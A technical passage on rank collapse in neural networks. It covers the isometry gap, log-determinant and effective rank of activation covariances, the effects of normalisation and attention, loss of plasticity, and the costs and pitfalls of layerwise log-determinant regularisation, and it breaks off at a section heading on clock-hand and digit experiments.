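The log-determinant mixes the size of a cloud of activations with its shape, and rank collapse concerns only shape. Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2023), in *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings*, separate the two. For an $n$-by-$n$ Gram matrix $G$ they define the isometry as

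$$\mathcal I(G)=\frac{\det(G)^{1/n}}{\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

The isometry $\mathcal I(G)$ is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of $G$ divided by their arithmetic mean, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal and 0 if $G$ is singular. Multiplying all activations by a constant leaves it unchanged. The isometry gap is $-\log\mathcal I(G)$, which ranges from 0 to infinity.

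For two activation vectors with lengths $a$ and $b$ and angle $\theta$ between them, the isometry is $2ab\sin\theta/(a^2+b^2)$. (Joudaki and colleagues print the formula without the factor 2, which would make its maximum one half.) Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity 0.9 have an isometry of 0.44 and a gap of 0.83. If the similarity rises to 0.99, the gap is 1.96.

The definition also works for a covariance matrix, and rearranging it splits the log-determinant into size and shape:

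$$\log\det\Sigma=d\,\log\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{d}-d\cdot\text{gap}(\Sigma)$$

The gap is closely related to the effective rank. Let $p_i$ be each eigenvalue's share of the trace, and let $u$ be the even distribution, with $1/d$ for each direction. Then

$$\text{gap}(\Sigma)=D(u\,\|\,p),\qquad \log(\text{effective rank})=\log d-D(p\,\|\,u)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now computed with sums instead of integrals. The two measures use the same divergence in opposite directions. In $D(u\,\|\,p)$ every direction has weight $1/d$, so a single direction without variance makes the gap infinite. In $D(p\,\|\,u)$ each direction has a weight equal to its share of the variance, so an empty direction contributes nothing.

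### Equal lengths cannot lower isometry

Joudaki and colleagues prove that if we divide each activation vector by its length, the isometry stays the same or rises. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the lengths, all positive, $D_a$ the diagonal matrix that contains them, and $\widetilde G$ the Gram matrix of the rescaled vectors. Then $G=D_a\widetilde GD_a$, so

$$\det G=\det\widetilde G\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{n}a_i^2$$

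The diagonal entries of $\widetilde G$ are all 1 and those of $G$ are $a_i^2$. The mean diagonal entry is therefore 1 after rescaling and $\frac1n\sum a_i^2$ before. If $G$ is not singular, dividing one isometry by the other cancels $\det\widetilde G$ and leaves

$$\frac{\mathcal I(\widetilde G)}{\mathcal I(G)}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2}{\big(\prod_i a_i^2\big)^{1/n}}\ge1$$

because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean of the same numbers. If $G$ is singular, both isometries are 0. The geometric mean of the lengths is also at most their average $\bar a$, so the ratio is at least $1+\mathrm{var}(a)/\bar a^2$. For perpendicular vectors of lengths 1 and 3, the isometry rises from 0.6 to 1. That is a factor of 1.67, against a guaranteed 1.25.

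The proof makes no assumption about the weights, so it holds during and after training. In a ten-layer tanh network on CIFAR-10, Joudaki and colleagues found that no normalisation step lowered the isometry, before or after training. They found the same in the last six layers of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. There they compared the vectors of different tokens (the pieces of text the model reads). GPT-2's normalisation layers also have learned scales, which the proof doesn't cover.

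Rescaling vectors leaves the angles between them unchanged, so it can't separate vectors that are already parallel. Before rescaling, layer normalisation also subtracts each vector's own mean over the units, which can lower isometry. In a layer of two units, this subtraction puts every vector on the same line, even vectors that were perpendicular, but in a wide layer it removes only one direction out of many.

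### Normalisation and activation functions over many layers

Subtracting the mean stops the ReLU drift towards parallel vectors because it removes the shared positive component. Joudaki and colleagues calculate how quickly vectors then spread apart in a very wide network with Gaussian weights and layer normalisation after each activation function. The rate depends on a number they call the isometry strength, $\beta$. If a unit's inputs are standard normal, $\beta$ is 1 plus the share of its output's variance that the best-fitting straight line fails to explain. It is 1 for a linear unit, 1.15 for a sine, 1.27 for ReLU and 1.36 for a step function. The same formula gives about 1.07 for tanh.

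If $\rho$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two inputs, each layer divides $\rho/(1-\rho)$ by at least $\beta$. For two inputs with similarity 0.9, this ratio starts at $0.9/0.1=9$. One ReLU layer reduces the ratio to at most 7.1, which corresponds to a similarity of at most 0.877, and 19 layers bring the similarity below 0.1. Without normalisation, a single ReLU layer would instead raise the similarity from 0.9 to 0.91. If the batch contains duplicates, $\rho$ is 1 and no number of layers separates them.

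In networks with ten layers or fewer, activation functions with a larger $\beta$, which produce faster separation, also reduced the CIFAR-10 training loss more quickly. Joudaki and colleagues found no such relation in deeper networks and suspect the cause is exploding gradients, which grow exponentially with depth.

Batch normalisation makes the units' variances equal, so by the same proof it can't lower the isometry of the covariance matrix. Unlike rescaling whole vectors, it changes the angles between inputs, so it can work without a nonlinear function. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that in linear networks of width $d$ with batch normalisation and weak random layers, the number of directions with appreciable variance stays at least of order $\sqrt d$ at any depth. The proof assumes full-rank inputs and zero-mean weights. Their simulations of networks a million layers deep followed this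 pattern, with and without skip connections.

Better separation can come with larger gradients. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Joudaki et al., 2023) gives the example of a batch that contains the same image twice. The two copies have identical activation vectors at every layer, but if one copy changes slightly, a deep enough batch-normalised network makes the two vectors perpendicular. Such a large effect from a tiny change in the input suggests a large gradient. With Gaussian weights, gradients in these networks grow exponentially with depth whatever the input.

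Meterez and colleagues avoid this with random orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate the activations without stretching them. For linear activations and a batch as large as the width, they prove that the expected isometry gap shrinks exponentially with depth and that the expected logarithm of the gradient's size stays below a bound that doesn't depend on depth. The bounds are loose because the number of layers needed to shrink the gap grows at least with the square of the width, and the gradient bound grows with the fifth power of the width. Nonlinear activations disturb the rotation, and gradients explode again. To counter this, they scaled down the input to tanh and sine units so that the units act almost linearly. Networks of very different depths, up to 1,000 layers for tanh, then trained at similar speed on CIFAR-10.

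Feng and colleagues find that normalisation layers modestly reduce a different rank, the number of directions in which a small change to one input changes the output. Dividing a vector by its length discards the length, which removes one direction. The vectors of different inputs can spread apart at the same time, so this finding need not contradict the results above.

### What the log-determinant reveals about collapse

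The table below shows five possible spectra for a layer of 512 units.

| Eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ | Log-determinant | Isometry gap | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0 | 0 | 512 |
| 511 at 1, one at $10^{-12}$ | −27.6 | 0.05 | 511 |
| 511 at 1, one at 0 | −∞ | ∞ | 511 |
| One at 1, 511 at 0.001 | −3,530 | 1.07 | 15.6 |
| The same with all activations 100 times larger | 1,186 | 1.07 | 15.6 |

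A single dead unit makes the log-determinant minus infinity, as in the third row. The layer in the last row has two thirds of its variance in one direction, yet its log-determinant is far above that of the layer whose variance is evenly spread. We therefore can't tell from a low or high log-determinant alone whether a layer has collapsed.

A lower bound on the log-determinant becomes informative once there is also an upper bound on the trace. Suppose the average variance is at most 1, so $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\le d$, and one direction holds a share $p$ of the total. The log-determinant is then highest if the other $d-1$ directions share the rest equally:

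$$\log\det\Sigma\le\log(pd)+(d-1)\log\frac{(1-p)\,d}{d-1}$$

For 512 units and $p=0.9$, the right side is about −1,169, or −2.28 per unit. A layer with a higher log-determinant must have less than 90% of its variance in its strongest direction. If the log-determinant is only known to be above −4.58 per unit, that limit rises to 99%. So the two bounds together exclude collapse onto a line, even when the log-determinant is far below zero.

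Keeping every direction from collapsing requires a much higher log-determinant. If the log-determinant is at least $B$ and the trace is at most $d$, the same argument shows that the smallest eigenvalue exceeds $e^{B-1}$. This bound is about 0.00002 at $B=-10$ and effectively zero at $B=-1{,}169$.

Because the covariance is computed from centred activations, this guarantee doesn't prevent the uncentred activations from all pointing in nearly the same direction. If all 512 units have mean 10 and the covariance matrix is the identity, the log-determinant is 0 and the trace is 512, but the activation vectors of any two inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 because the mean is much longer than the deviations from it. The next layer's biases can subtract the mean, but the gradients for its weights still point in nearly the same direction for every input.

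Bounding the trace of the uncentred matrix $C=\Sigma+\mu\mu^{\top}$ by $d$, together with a lower bound on $\log\det\Sigma$, limits the size of the mean $\mu$. If $\log\det\Sigma\ge -d$, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\ge d/e$, so $\|\mu\|^2\le(1-1/e)\,d\approx 0.63d$. Tanh units always satisfy the trace bound because their outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, but ReLU units need a separate constraint.

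### Rank in trained networks

Trained networks also lose rank with depth, although their activations rarely come close to lying on a single line. Feng and colleagues examined six image classifiers trained on ImageNet: two convolutional networks, two transformers and two networks built from fully connected layers. The full matrix of derivatives required too much computation, so they measured how many independent directions in a 16-by-16-pixel patch still affected each layer. The number fell with depth in all three types of network.

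They also projected the last hidden layer onto its strongest principal directions and counted how many it took to keep 95% of the original accuracy.

| Network | Units in the last hidden layer | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 149 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 131 |
| GluMixer-24 | 384 | 199 |
| ResMLP-S24 | 384 | 196 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 344 |
| ViT-T | 192 | 109 |

The log-determinant of ResNet-50's last layer would be strongly negative, but the network works well. This fits the earlier point that a classifier's final layer may discard most of its input. The layer's low dimension does mean that the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes can't all vary independently. Feng and colleagues found that ResNet-50's score for "hamster" is nearly a fixed weighted sum of its scores for a few other classes, with the largest weight on "broccoli". They expect such dependences to cause errors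 on unfamiliar kinds of images.

### Attention layers

In a transformer, the vectors of different tokens in the same input can become parallel. An attention layer applies a linear map to every token's vector, then replaces each vector with a weighted average of the results. Averaging makes the vectors more similar, and if every token weighted all tokens equally, one layer would make them identical.

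Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas showed in 2021 how fast rank collapse happens in a network made only of attention layers. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) restates their bound: after $l$ layers, the tokens' distance from their common mean is at most $(4\beta)^{3^l}$ times the initial distance, where $\beta$ depends on the size of the weight matrices. If $4\beta=0.9$, the bound is 0.73 after one layer, 0.06 after three and about $10^{-11}$ after five. When $4\beta$ is above 1, the bound does not guarantee convergence. Once the tokens are identical, the gradient of some attention weights also vanishes, because changing which tokens a token attends to has no effect.

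Real transformers also have skip connections, and *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that these obstruct collapse for almost all weights. Daneshmand and colleagues' result for linear skip networks need not conflict with this. A matrix of the form $I+\gamma W$ is almost never singular, so the exact rank is preserved, but the ratio between the singular values can still grow without limit.

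Whether layer normalisation prevents rank collapse is more contested. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* reports later work showing that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from 1 to full. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* argues that the protection layer normalisation is known to give fully connected networks doesn't carry over to attention.

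Measurements on trained models show partial collapse. *Analyzing the Mechanism of Attention Collapse in VGGT from a Dynamics Perspective* (2025) reports that in VGGT, a vision transformer, attention in early blocks picks out distinct regions of the image, while in deep blocks nearly all tokens attend to the same areas. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes groups of tokens with cosine similarity 1 to each other, while other tokens remain distinct.

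Changing the attention mechanism can help limit rank collapse. *Integral Transformer* (2025) compares standard attention with three variants that filter out noise. In language models of 125 million and 1.2 billion parameters, the variants' attention matrices had a higher effective rank than those of standard attention on more than half of the text samples. The advantage was smaller in the larger model.

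*Force without transmission* (October 2026) tested whether an extra training objective can reverse rank collapse. The experimenters collapsed transformers of 12 and 24 layers by gradually weakening their skip connections. None recovered when left alone for 4,000 more steps. The experimenters then kept the skip connections weak and tried five versions of a loss term that pushes activations apart. None of the five restored the rank in any of eight collapsed networks, even when the push was four times as strong. The rank recovered only when the experimenters strengthened the skip connections again.

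A log-determinant term also acts on activations through gradients that must pass back through the collapsed layers. Its gradient with respect to $\Sigma$ is $\Sigma^{-1}$, which grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero. But even a large gradient at the activations changes little if almost none of it reaches the weights. The experiment tested whether collapse could be repaired, so it does not show whether a loss term present from the start can prevent it.

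### Loss of plasticity

Networks that train on a long sequence of tasks often become worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. In a simplified, linearised network, each step multiplies each component of the error by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ an eigenvalue of a related matrix. After 1,000 steps with $\eta=0.01$, a component with $\lambda=1$ falls to 0.004% of its starting size, while one with $\lambda=0.01$ is still at 90%. If most eigenvalues are small when a new task begins, the network can't learn the task in the available time.

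A standard approximation links the Hessian's rank to activations by writing each layer's part of the Hessian as a Kronecker product of two matrices, one of which is the matrix of second moments of the layer's input activations. The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two ranks, so degenerate activations mean a degenerate Hessian. Prakash and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss, one that rewards a high effective rank of the activations and an L2 regularisation term that penalises large weights. They call the combination L2-ER.

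L2-ER preserved plasticity on three sequences of image classification tasks and on a task where a simulated ant has to walk while the friction of the ground keeps changing. L2 regularisation alone failed on one of these four tests, a series of two-class ImageNet problems. The effective-rank term alone and ordinary training both failed on all four.

The effective-rank term, a spectral reward on activations, wasn't enough without a limit on the weights. The log-determinant, which has no upper bound, may need such a limit too. Prakash and colleagues didn't test the log-determinant, and they have no results for language models.

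Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, work on the weights directly. During training, the singular values of a weight matrix $W$ spread apart. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by $W^{\top}$, which nearly eliminates its components along directions with small singular values. Learning slows down if a new task needs those directions. To isolate the effect, they initialized networks with some singular values at 1 and the rest near 0.00001. Networks with fewer large singular values needed more steps to fit a set of handwritten digits.

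Their remedy, SingularClip, periodically clips every singular value of every weight matrix to the range from $1/c$ to $c$ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. The result is the closest matrix to the original with singular values in that range. With $c=2$, SingularClip kept higher training accuracy than six other methods on five continual-learning benchmarks. The comparison uses only training accuracy because several of the tasks consist of memorising random labels.

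In reinforcement learning, SingularClip's benefit depended on how many gradient steps the agent took per environment step. With one, a standard agent did better without any intervention. With four or eight, SingularClip and periodic resets of the network both helped, and SingularClip helped more. When SingularClip replaced the resets in BRO, a stronger agent, it improved performance for about 800,000 steps, after which the two versions performed alike.

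A linear layer with a square weight matrix changes the log-determinant by $2\sum_i\log\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values. Clipping them at $c=2$ limits the decrease to $2\log2\approx1.39$ nats per unit per layer. A wide layer of random Gaussian weights lowers the log-determinant by only about 1 nat per unit, so it already meets that limit on average. Clipping changes such a layer mainly by raising the few singular values close to zero, which would otherwise make some directions vanish within a few layers.

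## Maximising the log-determinant in every layer

SingularClip keeps weight matrices away from collapse. A more direct approach is to measure the spread of each layer's activations during training and reward it in the loss. Rutquist did this for networks that learn from films without labels. Let $a_{l,k,t}$ be the activation of unit $k$ in layer $l$ for frame $t$, and let $\Sigma_l$ be the activation covariance matrix of layer $l$. Training minimises

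$$f=\sum_l c_l\sum_t\sum_k\big(a_{l,k,t}-a_{l,k,t-1}\big)^2-\sum_l\gamma_l\log\det\Sigma_l$$

The constants $c_l$ and $\gamma_l$ weight the layers. Rutquist set every $\gamma_l$ to 10 and doubled $c_l$ from each layer to the next, from 1 in the first layer to 256 in the ninth and last.

### Why the two terms need each other

The first term penalises change between successive frames. It rests on a "slowness prior", the assumption that relevant information changes slowly and noise quickly. By itself, this term can be minimised by setting all weights to zero, because the activations then never change. The second term rules out this useless solution because the log-determinant is minus infinity there.

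The second term alone rewards noise as much as signal, since both add variance. Suppose a layer has two linear units. One copies a slow signal with variance 1 and a mean squared change of 0.01 per frame. The other copies noise with variance 1 that is independent from frame to frame, so its mean squared change is 2. If a unit multiplies its signal by $w$, and the mean squared change of that signal is $D$, then over $T$ frames the unit contributes

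$$c\,T\,w^2D-\gamma\log w^2$$

plus a constant. The minimum is at $w^2=\gamma/(cTD)$. The slow signal therefore ends up with 200 times the variance of the noise, although both started with the same variance. If the layer had only one unit, the minimum would copy the slow signal and drop the noise.

### Valpola's penalty

A layerwise log-determinant had appeared five years earlier in Valpola's *From Neural PCA to Deep Unsupervised Learning* (2014), which trained an autoencoder to reconstruct each layer's clean activations from activations computed on a noisy input. As with smoothing, the network could meet this objective by making its activations constant. Valpola prevented this with a penalty, containing the log-determinant, that pulls every eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of each layer's covariance matrix towards 1.

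The simplest way to do that is to add up $(\lambda_i-1)^2$, but this costs the same at $\lambda=0$ as at $\lambda=2$, and only the first is a collapse. Valpola used the sum of $\lambda_i-\log\lambda_i-1$ instead:

| Eigenvalue | $(\lambda-1)^2$ | $\lambda-\log\lambda-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 9 | 1.61 |

Close to 1 the second penalty is about half the first, so the choice matters only when some eigenvalue is far from 1.

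Summed over the eigenvalues, the penalty is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\log\det\Sigma-d$. This is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ from a standard Gaussian. To check this, write $f$ for the first density and $g$ for the second. Then

$$D(f\,\|\,g)=-h(f)-\int f\log g=-\frac d2\log(2\pi e)-\frac12\log\det\Sigma+\frac d2\log(2\pi)+\frac12\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$$

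The terms in $2\pi$ cancel, leaving $\frac12(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\log\det\Sigma-d)$. This is the divergence of the matching Gaussian, so the penalty can be zero even when the activations are not Gaussian, for example when they are spread evenly around the circle of radius $\sqrt2$.

Valpola also added the squared length of the mean vector to the loss to keep the mean near zero. His covariance matrix is uncentred. If it were centred, the mean would be free to drift without this term.

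### The push on each activation vector

Gradient descent needs to know how the log-determinant changes when one activation vector moves. Let $\delta_i=a^{(i)}-\mu$ be the deviation of the $i$-th vector from the mean of a batch of $n$. A small change $d\Sigma$ changes the log-determinant by $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}d\Sigma)$. Moving the vectors by $da^{(i)}$ gives

$$d\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i\big(da^{(i)}\,\delta_i^{\top}+\delta_i\,da^{(i)\top}\big)$$

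The mean moves too, but its contribution vanishes because the deviations add up to zero. Substituting leaves $\frac2n\sum_i\delta_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}da^{(i)}$, so the gradient for one vector is

$$\frac{\partial\log\det\Sigma}{\partial a^{(i)}}=\frac2n\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta_i$$

If $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ and a vector has deviation $\delta=(1,\,0.1)$, it is one standard deviation out in each direction. Then $\Sigma^{-1}\delta=(1,\,10)$, so the push is ten times stronger along the low-variance direction.

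Relative to the existing spread, the gradient is 100 times larger in the thin direction than in the wide one. If the learning rate times the factor $2/n$ is 0.001, one step moves the deviation to $(1.001,\,0.11)$. Every other vector stretches by the same factors in each direction, so the standard deviation grows by 0.1% in the wide direction and 10% in the thin one. The log-determinant rises by about 0.19, almost all of it from the thin direction.

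### A training signal in every layer

When the only loss is at the output, its gradient has to pass back through every later layer before it reaches the first. If each layer halves the gradient, the first of ten layers receives 1/512 of the gradient that the last one does. The gradient of a log-determinant term in the first layer passes through only the derivative of that layer's own nonlinear function before it reaches the layer's weights. Rutquist gives this as a reason his objective avoids vanishing gradients.

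The problem was worse than usual in Valpola's network because shortcuts carried detail from each encoder layer straight to the decoder. The shortcuts learned first, which left the higher layers a shrinking share of the reconstruction error to learn from. Valpola therefore gave every layer its own reconstruction loss and used the eigenvalue penalty to keep that loss from collapsing the layer.

The log-determinant term gives each layer a direct gradient, but that gradient carries no information about the task, so the objective also needs a term that selects what the layer should represent. Rutquist did not compare different weights for the layers' log-determinant terms, so we can't tell from his results how much the terms in the early layers helped.

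### Computing the term

For one layer of $d$ units and a batch of $n$ inputs, the computation runs as follows.

1. Run the batch forward and subtract the mean from the layer's activation vectors.
2. Multiply the table of deviations by its transpose and divide by $n$ to get $\Sigma$. This takes about $d^2n$ multiplications.
3. Add a small constant $\varepsilon$, the ridge, to every diagonal entry. This adds $\varepsilon$ to every eigenvalue, as noise of variance $\varepsilon$ in every unit would.
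4. Find the Cholesky factor, the lower triangular matrix $L$ with positive diagonal for which $LL^{\top}=\Sigma+\varepsilon I$. This takes about $d^3/6$ multiplications and as many subtractions. The log-determinant is $2\sum_j\log L_{jj}$.
5. Use $L$ to solve for $\frac2n(\Sigma+\varepsilon I)^{-1}\delta_i$ for every input, at a cost of another $d^2n$ multiplications or so.
6. Multiply the result by $\gamma_l$, combine it with the gradient that arrives from later layers, and continue backwards.

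With $\varepsilon=0$, the squared diagonal entry $L_{jj}^2$ is the variance of unit $j$ that units 1 to $j-1$ can't linearly predict. For the almost singular three-unit matrix from earlier, the diagonal of $L$ is 1, 1 and 0.1, so the log-determinant is $2\log0.1\approx-4.6$, as before. A ridge of 0.01 raises it to −3.2, so even a small ridge can make nearly redundant units look less redundant.

Step 4 takes the same amount of computation for any batch size, so it becomes insignificant for large batches, as Rutquist writes. He says this of the determinants as a whole, but steps 2 and 5 take more computation as the batch grows. His clock network had 784 inputs and layers of 144, 121, 100, 81, 64, 49, 36, 25 and 16 units. For a batch of 240,000 frames, the size he used in his second experiment, forming the nine covariance matrices takes about 15 billion multiplications, and factorising them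 takes about 1.1 million. The forward pass takes about 39 billion, so forming the covariance matrices adds more than a third to it.

For wide layers and small batches, the factorisation is the expensive part. A layer of 4,096 units with a batch of 256 needs about 16 billion multiplications for steps 2 and 4. The centred Gram matrix $K$ of the same batch has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $n\Sigma$, so

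$$\log\det(\Sigma+\varepsilon I)=d\log\varepsilon+\log\det\Big(I+\frac{K}{n\varepsilon}\Big)$$

and the right side needs only about 0.27 billion.

Erdogan, Pehlevan and Erdogan (2025), in *Error Broadcast and Decorrelation as a Potential Artificial and Natural Learning Mechanism*, used a related shortcut, updating the inverse matrix from batch to batch instead of recomputing it. Their method trains each layer so that its activations are uncorrelated with the network's output error. Activations of zero would meet that aim, so they also added a log-determinant term to every layer. Their fully connected networks took 7 to 8 times as long to train as with ordinary backpropagation, but this figure covers the whole method, not just the log-determinant term.

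Erdogan and colleagues found the activation term too cumbersome in convolutional layers, so they used the log-determinant of a matrix built from the weights instead. This version can't detect a dead ReLU unit, because the unit's weights may look normal.

### Batches smaller than the layer

If a batch has no more inputs than the layer has units, $\Sigma$ is always singular, so step 4 fails without a ridge. With a ridge, each direction in which the batch has no variance contributes the constant $\log\varepsilon$, so the log-determinant term can affect only the directions in which the batch varies.

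Batches a little larger than the layer are also a problem. Suppose a layer has 512 units that are independent standard Gaussians, so its true variance is the same in every direction. By random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix measured on a batch of 1,024 inputs lie between about 0.09 and 2.9. For the same deviation, the push is then about 34 times as strong along the direction with the least measured variance as along the direction with the most, and the direction with the least variance will be different in the next batch. With four inputs per unit, the ratio falls to 9.

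Rutquist avoided the problem by using a large sample. Each covariance matrix in his second experiment came from 1,000 films of 240 frames. Frames from one film resemble each other, so the 240,000 vectors contain less information than the same number of independent vectors would. But even if each film contributed only one independent vector, there would be about seven times as many vectors as the 144 units in the clock network's widest layer.

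When such batches are too expensive, a running average can stand in for them. Erdogan and colleagues updated each layer's matrix of second moments as

$$M\leftarrow\rho M+(1-\rho)\,\frac1n\sum_i a^{(i)}a^{(i)\top}$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Five batches of 128 inputs are enough to give a layer of 512 units a matrix of full rank. Only the current batch carries a gradient, which shrinks by the factor $1-\rho$, and the older activations come from slightly outdated weights.

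Demirel and colleagues added stored activation vectors from previous steps to the current batch before computing the covariance matrix. At each step they also projected the vectors onto a random subspace, for example 128 of 384 dimensions, and computed the log-determinant there. Together, the two methods gave them four vectors per dimension in their image experiments, and they saw no measurable harm from the outdated vectors.

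Using random subspaces weakens the penalty. For example, if a layer has two units, one with variance 1 and the other constant, the log-determinant is minus infinity, but the log-variance along a random direction averages −1.39. Demirel and colleagues prove that the average penalty over random subspaces is still minimised only at mean zero and identity covariance, and that it approaches the full penalty as the subspace's dimension grows.

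Shrinkage instead corrects the measured matrix by replacing $\Sigma$ with $(1-\alpha)\Sigma+\alpha mI$, where $m$ is the average variance of the units and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, the eigenvalues 0.09 and 2.9 become about 0.18 and 2.7, and their ratio falls from 34 to about 15. Unlike a fixed ridge, shrinkage adapts to the scale of the activations, so it can't stop a layer from raising the log-determinant by making its activations larger.

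### Keeping the scale in check

That growth has no limit in a ReLU network. Doubling the first layer's weights and every hidden layer's biases doubles all the hidden activations, which raises every hidden layer's log-determinant. Halving the last hidden layer's outgoing weights then keeps the output unchanged. Under plain gradient descent, the growth slows as the scale $s$ increases, because the gradient of $\log s$ is $1/s$, but it never stops.

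Rutquist's smoothing penalty limits the scale only of activations that change from frame to frame. In his second experiment, each film showed a single handwritten digit, and the penalty did not apply between films. A unit whose activation was constant within each film but differed between digits could therefore have grown without penalty, and the limit on its scale would have come from the tanh function.

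Bounded units like these are the simplest fix. The clipped ReLU that Bozkurt and colleagues used keeps activations between 0 and 1. Each unit's variance is therefore at most 1/4, and the log-determinant of the covariance of $d$ such units is at most $-d\log 4$. As with tanh, a unit comes closest to the variance limit by saturating, with half its activations at 0 and half at 1.

Erdogan and colleagues instead gave each unit a power target $P$ by adding $(p_k-P)^2$ to the loss for every unit $k$, where $p_k$ is the unit's mean squared activation. When every unit meets the target, the log-determinant is at most $d\log P$ by Hadamard's inequality, and it reaches this maximum only if the units are uncorrelated and have mean zero. The penalty adds negligible computation, but because it sets a target for each unit separately, it also restricts how variance is shared between units.

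A third option is to replace the maximisation with an entropy floor, a lower bound on the entropy of each layer. Rutquist planned to do this with an optimiser that can handle constraints. Training would then minimise the smoothing penalty subject to $\log\det\Sigma_l\ge B_l$ for some chosen $B_l$. A layer above its floor would not be pushed to raise its entropy further, and the optimiser would in effect set each $\gamma_l$ itself.

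A layer can meet a lower bound on the log-determinant even if its activations vary little in one direction, provided they vary enough in the others to compensate. Valpola imposed a stricter condition by automatically adjusting the weight of his penalty to keep every layer's smallest eigenvalue above 0.7.

### The optimum with a trace penalty

The fourth option is to penalise total variance, which treats all directions alike. Demirel and colleagues give the covariance part of such a loss as

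$$\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{tr}}}2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\frac\gamma2\log\det(\Sigma+\varepsilon I)$$

where $\lambda_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $\gamma$ are positive weights. Both terms are sums over eigenvalues, so each eigenvalue can be optimised separately. The derivative with respect to $\lambda_i$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{tr}}}2-\frac{\gamma}{2(\lambda_i+\varepsilon)}$$

and it is zero at $\lambda_i=\gamma/\lambda_{\mathrm{tr}}-\varepsilon$. The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. The same value is best for every direction, and the optimum is an isotropic covariance matrix, a multiple of the identity:

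$$\Sigma^{*}=\max\Big(\frac{\gamma}{\lambda_{\mathrm{tr}}}-\varepsilon,\;0\Big)\,I$$

Valpola's penalty is the case $\varepsilon=0$ with equal weights, which gives the identity.

The ridge $\varepsilon$ has to be small compared with $\gamma/\lambda_{\mathrm{tr}}$. If $\gamma/\lambda_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the optimum is a covariance matrix of zeros, which is the collapse that the log-determinant term is meant to prevent.

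With $\varepsilon=0$, the loss goes to infinity as any eigenvalue approaches zero, so a training run whose loss stays finite never reaches a singular covariance matrix. If the total of Valpola's penalty is at most $H$, no eigenvalue is below $e^{-(H+1)}$, which is about 0.00002 at $H=10$. This bound holds only for the inputs used to compute the covariance matrix, and a large training step can still land on a singular or nearly singular matrix.

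A ridge makes the barrier finite. For $\gamma=\lambda_{\mathrm{tr}}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the value Demirel and colleagues used, removing all variance from one direction raises this term by about 4.1 over its minimum. Training can favour the collapse if it lowers the rest of the loss by more than about 4.1 times the weight on this term.

### Why a collapsed layer is hard to rescue

The ridge also weakens the push when the layer needs it most. For a vector one standard deviation $s$ out along some principal axis, the push is $s/(s^2+\varepsilon)$, leaving out the factor $2/n$:

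| Standard deviation $s$ | Push without ridge | Push with $\varepsilon=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 0 | undefined | 0 |

The push is largest at $s=\sqrt\varepsilon$ and falls towards zero as $s$ shrinks further. A direction with no variance gets no push, because the vectors have no deviation along it to amplify.

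Removing the ridge doesn't solve this in practice. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors swamp eigenvalues smaller than about a ten-millionth of the largest, which corresponds to a standard deviation about 3,000 times smaller than the largest. The Cholesky factorisation can then fail because it has to take the square root of a negative number.

A layer's log-determinant also cannot separate two units with identical incoming weights. Their activations are equal for every input, and swapping them leaves $\Sigma+\varepsilon I$ unchanged, so the gradient of the log-determinant is the same for both. They stay identical unless another part of the loss, or a difference in their outgoing weights, separates them. A dead ReLU unit has zero derivative for every input, so no gradient passes through it to its incoming weights.

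A nearly collapsed layer can also lead researchers to give the log-determinant term too small a weight, because the term's gradient can be unusually large there. When Demirel and colleagues added the term to existing training methods, they chose the weight so that the term supplied a fixed 6% of the total gradient. To avoid this problem, they used the same reference value for the term's gradient with every method instead of measuring the gradient on each network.

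## Experiments that maximise entropy in hidden layers

A clean test of a log-determinant term would train the same network with and without it and change nothing else. Erdogan and colleagues came closest to this, in networks with two or three hidden layers. Rutquist's experiments include no run without the term. *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (Peer, Keulen and colleagues, 2022) compares much deeper networks with and without a related term, but that term depends only on each unit's variance and ignores correlations between units. In 2023 Bozkurt and colleagues built the log-determinant into a training method that differs from ordinary training in several other ways.

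### Clock hands and handwritten digits

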